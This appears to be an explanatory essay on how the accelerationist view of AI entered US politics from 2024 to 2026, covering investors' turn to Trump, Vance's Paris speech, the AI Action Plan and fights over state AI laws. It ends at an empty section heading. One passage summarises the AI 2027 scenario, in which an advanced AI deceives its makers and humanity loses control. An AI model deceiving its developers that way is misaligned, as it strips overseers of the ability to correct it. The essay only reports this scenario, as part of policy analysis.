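# How the accelerationist view of AI entered US politics, 2024 to 2025

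## What accelerationist investors said, and how some of them came to back Trump

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. It began online, and its earliest known text is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. During 2023, several well-known Silicon Valley investors began to support it. In 2024 and 2025, parts of its outlook reached Donald Trump's campaign and the White House, and appeared in Vice President J.D. Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025. Journalists often use the term "tech right" for the technology investors, founders and officials who backed Trump in 2024 or joined his administration. The tech right overlaps with e/acc, but no one can tell how a person votes from an e/acc tag on their profile.

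The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists concluded that advanced AI might escape human control and even cause human extinction, and they put money and careers into AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI. Accelerationists reject that priority. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the account @BasedBeffJezos and one of the movement's founders, wants civilization to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use. The founders tie this goal to a theory that life speeds the universe's drift toward disorder. Their policy view, which doesn't depend on the physics, is that governments should leave AI development alone. They generally think the risk of extinction is negligible, and argue that if it were real, many AIs competing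 in a free market would contain it better than a regulator could. Their disagreement with effective altruists is therefore partly about how to make AI safe.

Accelerationists call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers". Critics also use "safetyist" for someone who puts preventing AI catastrophe first in policy. These labels matter because AI policy covers many largely separate questions. One is whether the developer of a very large model should have to write a safety plan, as California's bill SB 1047 proposed in 2024. Others are who is liable when a model causes harm, whether a company may publish a model for anyone to download, whether Congress should override state AI laws (known as preemption), and how quickly a utility should get a permit for a power plant that feeds a data center. A person can want both fast permits and strict safety plans, and calling that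 person a decel reduces their views to a position on a single scale from slow to fast. Calling someone a doomer also treats an estimate of risk, which might be right or wrong, as a temperament.

A false dichotomy presents a choice as having only two options when others exist, or when people could have both. For example, a mayor might ask a town to choose between cars and safe children when a speed limit would allow both. Partisan sorting is the process by which views on an issue come to line up with party membership. In the 1970s, both American parties had many members on each side of the abortion question, but today a voter's party predicts their view fairly well. Negative polarization means taking a position because the other side opposes it, as when someone who never thought about gas stoves starts defending them after hearing that the other party wants to get rid of them. If enough lawmakers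 divide along the lines of a false dichotomy, the options it leaves out may stop being available in practice. The investors adopted a two-sided view before they aligned with a party.

### The manifesto

Marc Andreessen helped create the first widely used web browser, co-founded Netscape, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. In June 2023 he published an essay against the doomers. Gordon (2023) reported that he also warned in it that attempts to restrict even the worst AI output would lead to ever wider censorship. Four months later he set out a general theory in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023).

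Andreessen's argument is roughly that societies grow or die, and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. In his view, populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources run into limits, so only technology can sustain growth. He argues that markets direct technology better than planners do because buyers and sellers have the relevant knowledge. He also argues that the benefits spread widely, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the value it produces. He calls technology and markets together the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and describes it as a spiral of falling prices and rising wealth. For him, accelerationism is the deliberate effort to keep that spiral going.

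Andreessen presents AI as a universal problem solver. He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He describes deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been held back, as "a form of murder".

Andreessen's conclusion needs two premises he does not defend: that slowing any AI slows the AI that would have saved lives, and that AI will cause no deaths to weigh against those it prevents. A rule that made a company test its largest model for help with biological weapons would not obviously delay a program that reads X-rays, and Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in medicine. Andreessen could partly answer that the same general-purpose model may serve both the weapons-maker and the doctor, so delaying it delays both uses.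 He also had real opponents, since an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories in March 2023 to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. But such a pause on the very largest systems is much narrower than preventing AI in general, and the manifesto does not distinguish between the two.

Andreessen's list of enemies includes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. He gives "existential risk" as the first of its names, followed by sustainability, trust and safety (the industry's term for policing abuse on its platforms), tech ethics, risk management and several more. This groups researchers who worry about extinction with moderators who remove scams. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also attributes resentment to the people who hold them. 404 Media pointed out that he had the e/acc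 tag in his Twitter handle and had adopted the movement's language of good accelerationists against evil decels. His "patron saints" include @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, who helped write the 2022 newsletter. He leaves out the movement's stranger idea that AI might rightly succeed humanity, and in his version people remain the masters of the machines.

In October 2023 the accelerationist view was not tied to a party. Andreessen called his philosophy "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and wrote that it had supporters on the left and the right. Axios reported in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, listened to him, and that he was due to be a star guest at Schumer's AI forum the following week. Other Democrats were less receptive. That December Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary,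 warned against e/acc, which she called "effective acceleration", and told a defense conference, "You can't break things when you are talking about AI."

### Little Tech and the endorsement

The firm entered electoral politics that same month, when Horowitz announced that it would donate to "techno-optimist" candidates. According to *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024), it had put nearly $50 million into political committees by July 2024, most of it into Fairshake. Fairshake is the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Fairshake had spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democrats, in their primaries. In 2025 the firm helped fund a similar super PAC for AI, Leading the Future.

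On July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, explained what they wanted for the money. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to the large technology companies. They promised to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party", and to work in good faith with those in the middle. Then they listed six complaints against the federal government:

- agencies had used investigations and threats to hobble blockchain companies;
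- agencies were getting permission to do the same to AI;
- agencies were pressing banks to drop startups they disliked;
- agencies were blocking large companies from buying startups;
- defense and intelligence buyers favored big incumbents;
- the administration had proposed a tax on unrealized capital gains.

Andreessen and Horowitz give AI one line out of six in the piece, and they never mention AI safety, doomers or deceleration. They blame big companies that get rules written to keep newcomers out, a practice economists call regulatory capture. That complaint is about who may build AI, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous could share it.

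Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen recorded a podcast, *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), in which they endorsed Trump. Hetzner, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported three main arguments, the chief one about tax. Biden's Treasury wanted to tax unrealized gains, meaning increases in the value of things the owner has not sold, at 25 percent a year above a $100 million threshold. A founder's wealth is mostly a stake in a company that is hard to sell. When investors put in new money at a higher valuation, the founder becomes richer on paper but has no more cash. Andreessen argued that founders would therefore have to sell off pieces of the company every year to pay the tax. He predicted that they would give up and go to work for Google, and "venture capital just ends". He called the proposal "the final straw".

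On AI, the two objected to Biden's executive order, which they expected to hand control to the few firms that could afford the largest computers. Andreessen predicted "an OPEC of AI". They had urged the White House to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, arguing that a model is essentially linear algebra, so regulating the technology would mean regulating mathematics. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order. On crypto, they accused Biden's securities regulator of going "outside the law" to crush the industry through a series of enforcement cases, and they praised Trump for backing the whole field. Hetzner observed that neither man mentioned the collapse of the FTX exchange or venture firms' role in the run on Silicon Valley Bank, both of which had prompted some of the scrutiny.

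A story Horowitz told on the podcast suggests that Trump did not fully share the e/acc view of AI. Sherwood News reported that Horowitz recalled a dinner at which Trump called AI "very scary" but said that America had to win anyway, because otherwise China would. Accelerationists like Verdon also want speed, but they think the danger is negligible. If Horowitz's account is right, Trump wanted speed because of competition with China, and his position could change if China fell behind or the danger grew.

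### The meetings with Biden officials

After the election, Andreessen gave AI a larger part in his explanation for backing Trump. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), he told the journalist Bari Weiss in December that he had met Biden administration officials in May 2024 and found the meetings "absolutely horrifying". He came away believing that they wanted the government to control AI and let only a couple of cooperative companies thrive. He said they had told him flatly not to do AI startups. TechCrunch reported that the meetings played a key role in his endorsement.

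Andreessen had made part of this account public before the election. In the July podcast he said officials answered the point about mathematics with a reminder that the government made whole fields of physics secret in the nuclear era. He said they then told him, "verbatim", that they were capable of doing so again and "we will classify any area of math" that seemed to be heading in a bad direction. In January 2025 he told the story to Ross Douthat of The New York Times, and in the passage that Mind Matters quotes, the official's sentence begins "If we need to do that for math or A.I." The two versions can't both be verbatim, and they differ in meaning: the July one is a threat, while the January one describes a contingency that a national-security official might mention about almost any technology. In both, somebody brings up Cold War secrecy as a precedent, which would understandably alarm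 an investor in AI startups.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed the description, and TechCrunch reported that he had heard no such plan in the meetings he attended. Those may have been different meetings, and Altman was hardly a neutral witness, since OpenAI would probably be among any small group of favored companies. Andreessen had interests of his own too. When Weiss asked Altman whether big AI firms were trying to build regulatory barriers against small ones, he replied, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, that he wanted rules only for "new and untested" work at the frontier. Without a reply from the officials themselves, an outsider cannot tell whether they announced a policy, speculated aloud or tried to warn an investor off a bad bet.

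People on one side nonetheless now treat the story as fact. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser, replied "True" to a clip of it and added that the Biden staffers had gone on to work at Anthropic, the AI company. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, counted nearly 60 million views. The post as quoted there contains no first-hand knowledge of the meetings.

### How much of the turn was about AI

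Andreessen's own testimony points in two directions. In July 2024 the tax was what "tipped" him. By December the AI meetings had moved to the front. The dates do allow for AI to have mattered: the meetings came in May, the agenda and the endorsement in July, and he told the mathematics story at the time. But by December there was also more to gain from telling it, with a new administration choosing its AI policy and Andreessen spending, as The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* put it, about half his time at Trump's Florida residence. (The Free Press disclosed that he was a small early investor in it.)

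The donations suggest that crypto was a motive. Apart from the firm's gifts to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump, though it isn't possible to say how much of that sum each motive explains. Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century* quotes an earlier figure of $22 million from the firm to Fairshake, and describes the whole agenda as ordinary lobbying on an unusual scale. Antitrust is also part of the explanation. Selling a startup to a large company is one of the main ways a venture fund gets its money back, so regulators who block such sales hurt the fund, even though the buyers are the incumbents that the agenda attacks.

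Some of the discontent was older than these policies. Andreessen had supported Democrats from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He told Weiss that Trump's first victory left him disoriented and that he took six years to rebuild his view of the world. In the interview with Douthat, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, he complained that young people had "turned on capitalism". He described "soft totalitarianism" under Biden to the podcaster Joe Rogan, and social exile for those who left the Democrats (Hetzner, 2024). Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* takes the harshest view, that the policy talk covered a wish for access and power. Andreessen now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes. But people usually gain access to the candidates they support, whatever their reasons,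 so his seat is weak evidence for that view.

AI was probably a real grievance for these investors, but not enough on its own to make them back Trump. If Biden had dropped the tax and softened his position on crypto, one executive order and some bad meetings probably would not have led to the same endorsement. If so, accelerationism entered the Republican coalition partly because donors who held that view switched sides for other reasons.

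### Garry Tan

Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, the best-known program for new startups, and like Andreessen put "e/acc" on his social media profile. His political activity has mostly been in San Francisco. By March 2024 he had given about $400,000 to political causes there, including at least $100,000 toward the 2022 recall of Chesa Boudin, the city's progressive district attorney, and $20,000 toward the recall of school board members. He campaigns for more housing and police funding, and against the regulation of self-driving cars. His opponents were largely progressives in a heavily Democratic city. The San Francisco Standard in September 2023 and The New York Times in March 2024 reported that Tan identifies as a "moderate Democrat".

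In early September 2024, Tan gave a keynote at Reboot, a San Francisco conference run by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also spoke. Kevin Roberts, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, made a surprise appearance, and many of the sessions took up themes from Project 2025, Heritage's plan for a Republican administration. Tan's keynote does not by itself show that he supported Trump.

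In July 2024 Sacks posted a list of 17 technology and finance figures who supported Trump, which Fortune (2024) reproduced. It included Andreessen and Horowitz but not Tan. The list predates the November election, so it doesn't show what anyone did then. In January 2025 Tan left the board of GrowSF, a local political group, saying that he would spend more time on startups and AI "and in DC". His stated party remained the Democrats, and nothing in this record shows that he backed Trump.

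## What Vance said in Paris and what the administration did

On February 11, 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fortune (2025) described the speech as his first major policy address as vice president. Britain had started this series of international summits in 2023 under the name "AI Safety Summit". Before entering the Senate, Vance had run a venture fund, Narya Capital, with Andreessen among its backers. The Paris speech is a good place to look for signs of whether accelerationist ideas had reached the top of the government.

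### The speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. Near the start of his *Remarks* (2025), he said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He made four points. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner other countries chose. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship. Finally, AI growth should favor workers and create jobs.

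Halfway through the speech, in a passage on energy, Vance said the industry was "hungry for reliable power and high-quality semiconductors" and complained that friendly countries were losing their factories and driving reliable power off their grids. He then delivered the speech's best-known line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. So the line is partly advice to Europe about where to put its effort. It also presents building and safety as alternatives, though a government can pursue both, mostly through different officials.

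Much of the rest of the speech resembles Andreessen's writing. Vance treated restriction as the main danger, warning that it would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations and that a new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation kept innovators from taking risks. Andreessen had argued that delay would cause deaths, whereas Vance warned mostly of lost growth and national strength. Vance also said that demands for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already led the market. He promised to keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field", which borrows the vocabulary of Andreessen and Horowitz's Little Tech Agenda. His suspicion of incumbents is reasonable, but a rule that a company requests out of self-interest can still prevent harm.

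The transcript contains none of the movement's own jargon, such as "accelerate", "decel" or "doomer". Vance used the word "safety" five times. He used "risk" in some form three times: for conferences that are too "risk averse", for small firms risking fines under European privacy law, and for the risks he wanted innovators to take. He never mentioned a catastrophe caused by AI, either through weapons or through loss of human control. He came closest when he promised to keep adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

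That promise is one of several things in the speech that fit e/acc badly. Vance said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and would work with allies to keep adversaries from getting them. To do that, the government has to decide who may buy the most advanced computers, so it can't simply leave AI alone. Requiring AI to be free from bias is also a demand on the product. On jobs, Vance said, "We will always center American workers in our AI policy", and guaranteed them a say in major federal decisions. He also said AI would "never replace human beings", which conflicts with the view of those accelerationists who think AI might rightly succeed humanity.

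Vance closed with a story about a sword he had held the day before, which had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and concluded that holding back on AI would endanger the project Lafayette and the American founders began. This comparison treats the danger as a matter of who holds the tool, and leaves out the worry that a sufficiently capable AI might not stay under human control. He added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but he named none of those concerns and proposed nothing to deal with them.

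### The declaration and the reactions

The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, as Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. China signed, and an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, called the United States the outlier, though Britain also refused. The declaration was a non-binding text about open, inclusive and sustainable AI, so the refusal is better evidence of the administration's attitude to international rules than of its view of catastrophic risk.

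The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting precautionary regulation in favor of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new things without first asking the government. It called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and argued that heavy European rules would weaken Western companies and leave autocratic governments to fill the gap. That argument depends on the rules being heavy, and a requirement to report test results on a few of the largest models might not be. The article doesn't mention Vance's promises to workers or his closing remark on safety.

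Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more critical of Vance's speech in *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote at a Paris airport. He welcomed the passage on security and thought protecting models from theft could win bipartisan support. He also shared some of Vance's worry about large companies capturing regulators. But he objected that Big Tech was far from alone in warning of serious near-term risks. He pointed out that company leaders and staff kept raising the alarm even though they had little to gain from it under this administration.

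Brundage also suggested, while admitting he was reading between the lines, that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. The transcript only weakly supports this, since Vance never named an extreme risk. On jobs, Brundage wrote more bluntly that "there is no plan to ensure such an outcome right now". Sixteen months later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear how Vance's position would become policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

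### Both tribes

In March 2025 Vance spoke about workers to a friendlier audience at the American Dynamism Summit, which Andreessen Horowitz organized. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* described the speech as an attempt to mend a split in Trump's coalition between techno-optimists like Elon Musk and populists like Steve Bannon. Vance called himself "a proud member of both tribes" in his *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025). He also said he had been moved by "Marc's manifesto" about America, which he described as a text about a nation of builders. That description fits Marc Andreessen's 2020 essay *It's Time to Build* at least as well as his techno-optimist manifesto of 2023.

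Vance argued that the two tribes should make peace because they had the same enemy, the globalization of the previous forty years. He said cheap labor, whether in foreign factories or through immigration, had let companies put off innovating. Tariffs and tighter borders would push them to invest in machines, which would make American workers more productive and better paid. He cited the cash machine as a precedent, saying that more people work in customer service in finance now than when it was introduced. The precedent is weaker than he suggested. Banks did employ more tellers for decades, because the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, but the number of tellers has fallen since about 2010. A cash machine also takes over only one task, while the companies building general-purpose AI hope to automate many.

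Vance also told a story critical of technologists. At a Silicon Valley dinner around 2016 or 2017, he had asked a chief executive what would replace the sense of purpose people get from work. The executive answered, "Digital, fully immersive gaming", and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave. In the same speech, Vance acknowledged AI's risks ("Yes, there are concerns. Yes, there are risks") but argued for optimism, partly because China would not pass up the chance to use AI against its rivals.

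He went further in May, in an interview with Ross Douthat. *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) quotes the exchange. Vance said he could imagine waking up soon in "a world where there is no cybersecurity", with bank accounts no longer safe and satellite communications turned hostile or useless. "I'm worried about this stuff", he said, and added that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. That paper, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a scenario in which an advanced AI deceives its makers, and a committee from government and industry must choose between slowing down and racing on. If it chooses to race, humanity loses control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are the sort of people accelerationists call doomers. By July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and others were proposing to delay superintelligence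 until 2040.

Douthat asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He accepted that the situation might arise, a premise that a convinced accelerationist would have rejected. He objected that one country could not safely stop alone, but a verifiable agreement with China would weaken that objection. Although Vance's comments in an interview did not commit him or the administration to anything, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, praised them in *AI #117* as "Remarkably good thoughts!"

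### From the platform to the Action Plan

The Republican platform of July 2024 had two sentences on AI. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and they supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They called for speed only by implication, and they gave the complaint about left-wing ideas as much weight as the one about innovation. The platform already contained most of Vance's third point in Paris.

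Trump kept the promise on his first day by repealing Biden's order. The most important requirement he removed was that companies training a model above a very high threshold of computing power tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told officials to find and undo whatever agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of that leadership. It also commissioned an action plan to enhance "America's global AI dominance", which ML Strategies (2025) expected by mid-July. R Street considered the repeal, the replacement and the Paris speech a complete change of course within a month.

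Trump gave some of the work on AI policy to people from the investors' circle. Sacks, his AI and crypto adviser, was a venture capitalist who had hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a senior policy adviser on AI. His appointment angered populists, including the activist Laura Loomer, who attacked him in December 2024 for wanting to remove the per-country limits on green cards. Sacks brought the investors' suspicion of incumbents into the government. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators, much the same charge that Vance had made in Paris without naming a company.

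The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, with an introduction signed by Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Vance had not used the word "accelerate" in Paris, but it is in the heading of the plan's first part, "Accelerate AI Innovation". The plan calls for fewer federal rules, support for models that anyone can download, faster permits for data centers and power lines, and less federal money for states with burdensome AI laws. On the same day Trump regulated models' output, though only through government purchases, by ordering agencies to buy only language models that met standards of ideological neutrality.

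The plan also contains a good deal that a safety researcher could have written:

- On evaluation, it gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of testing the most advanced models for national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. The center is Biden's AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed the month before.
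- On interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, it proposes a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The stated reason is that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The program would also cover ways of keeping AI systems under control.
- On biosecurity, it would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. Biden's order had begun a similar scheme.

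These provisions are hard to reconcile with a government that regards safety as hand-wringing, but they place little burden on AI companies. The administration kept the parts of safety policy that produce knowledge, with testing that relies on developers' cooperation. Trump had repealed the largest firms' duty to report, and the plan does not restore it.

The administration's record on chips is less consistent. In Paris, Vance had promised to close adversaries' routes to AI. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it lifted the restriction in July. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there in return for a quarter of the revenue. A strict accelerationist might welcome these sales, but they are hard to reconcile with Vance's promise.

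### A "decel" president?

Some critics thought the investors had been fooled. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* calls Trump a "decel," the accelerationists' insult for someone who slows technology down. It argues that, whatever the White House says about speed, its other policies slow AI because tariffs raise the price of the equipment it runs on, and hostility to foreigners and universities drives away the researchers who build it.

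The part about tariffs has held up poorly for AI. In April 2025 the administration exempted semiconductors, computers and servers from its new "reciprocal" tariffs. Duties on steel, aluminum and copper did raise the cost of buildings and electrical equipment, but the industry did not decelerate. The largest American cloud companies increased their capital spending by well over half in 2025. Spending might have grown faster without tariffs, but no one can observe that.

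The stronger half of the argument is about brain drain. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and the number of new foreign students at American universities fell that autumn. The administration also proposed deep cuts to the National Science Foundation. Vance's defense of tight borders in March was about cheap labor, which doesn't describe researchers with doctorates in machine learning. Data-center spending in 2025 can't refute the brain-drain argument, because this kind of damage takes years to appear. The missing people are those who would have run laboratories in the 2030s.

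"Decel" is the wrong word for Trump, who clearly doesn't want AI slowed. The accelerationists got their way on AI rules but lost on trade and immigration, where the populists had the stronger claim to the president's support.

### The accord of 2026

By September 2026, nineteen months after Paris, Vance's language had moved closer to the accelerationists'. He rejected calls to slow AI down and described AI companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse", according to Sunil's (2026) *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. After a White House meeting with technology leaders at the end of that month, he complained of "a lot of doomerism". But in the same remarks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he warned that the most powerful models already posed significant cybersecurity risks, the worry he had raised with Douthat.

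The meeting produced a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on September 29 ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

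On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies set a deadline of December 31 for each company to have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models and to have hired an outside auditor, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Companies face no penalty for missing a date, Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

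As of early December 2026, the administration still opposed binding federal rules, as it had in 2025, but it had come to accept safety as a subject for the president. All six companies that signed the accord are large incumbents, whose interest in safety rules Vance had told his Paris audience to distrust. The accord closely resembles the voluntary promises Biden obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023, which included testing by outside experts. Three months later, Biden made some reporting compulsory in the order that Trump repealed on his first day back in office.

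## How lawmakers, voters and donors lined up

Lawmakers, voters and donors did not divide mainly by party over the accelerationist view after 2024. Democrats had already split over AI safety in the first large legislative fight on the subject, which took place in California shortly before Trump's victory.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The aim was to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

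Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator, Garry Tan's startup program, organized a protest letter from founders. OpenAI also opposed it. Most Democrats in the state legislature voted for the bill, but Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, wrote in August that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September, objecting that it sorted models by size without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

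Party affiliation did not reliably predict people's positions on SB 1047, but a clear party split was unlikely in California. Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, so any serious fight there had to be among Democrats. Several of the bill's opponents in Congress also represented the Bay Area, where the AI companies are. Still, the episode shows that in 2024 Democratic politicians did not yet treat safety rules for large models as a party cause.

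### The moratorium on state laws

The fight moved to Congress in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214, with no Democrat in favor. Members were voting on the whole budget, so the near-party-line split doesn't show where they stood on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted yes but later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. A no vote from her would have defeated the package.

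Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority if its provisions affect spending or revenue. To meet that condition, Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, tied it to federal broadband money. Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first Republican senators to publicly oppose it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also attacked it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' power to protect their citizens.

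Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. The new version would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of state law, including certain protections for children. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed an amendment that removed the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, with Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting against it.

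That count greatly overstates how much senators agreed. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them to remove it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied against the moratorium, told Woolf that in the small hours everyone realized "the votes weren't there". After that, senators who liked the moratorium had no reason to defend it in public, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The fight is good evidence that a few Republicans would defy the technology industry and the White House's allies on AI, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI, let alone that they agreed on which rules.

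The opponents' reasons also differed. Some Republicans were defending states' rights and would have objected to a federal ban on state laws on almost any subject. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a child protection law that her legislature had just passed. She told Woolf she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state" and also to have guardrails.

### Populists against the tech right

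The revolt exposed a division in Trump's coalition that Vance had tried to dismiss in March. The tech right and allies such as Cruz were on one side, and populists including Bannon, Greene and Hawley were on the other. The populists disliked the technology companies' power, and some had religious objections. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025, however, said they wanted to see AI "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down.

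The two camps argued face to face that September at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. Hawley told the audience that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanism is the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, defended AI at the same event. Later that month Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing program. Conference organizers favor speakers with strong opinions, so the dispute isn't evidence of how many Republicans were on each side. The bill is somewhat better evidence of cooperation between the parties, though only two senators introduced it.

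Supporters of preemption tried again in November, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to add it to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after objections from both parties. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some broadband money. The AI Action Plan had already included a version of this idea. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws in place.

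Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, pointed out that week that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Trump could threaten states and take them to court, but preemption needed an act of Congress or a favorable ruling. Because an executive order needs no votes, it doesn't show how many Republican lawmakers agreed with him, though his use of one suggests he couldn't count on their support.

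By 2026 the parties in Congress had separated more clearly on data centers than on AI as a whole. Newsweek scored every member's record from 1 for a skeptic to 5 for a booster. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported mixed results across the parties overall, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The scores depend on how journalists weigh votes and statements, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference. That difference is over buildings, electricity and water, and a lawmaker's view of those is weak evidence of whether they would require safety tests.

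### What voters and local officials wanted

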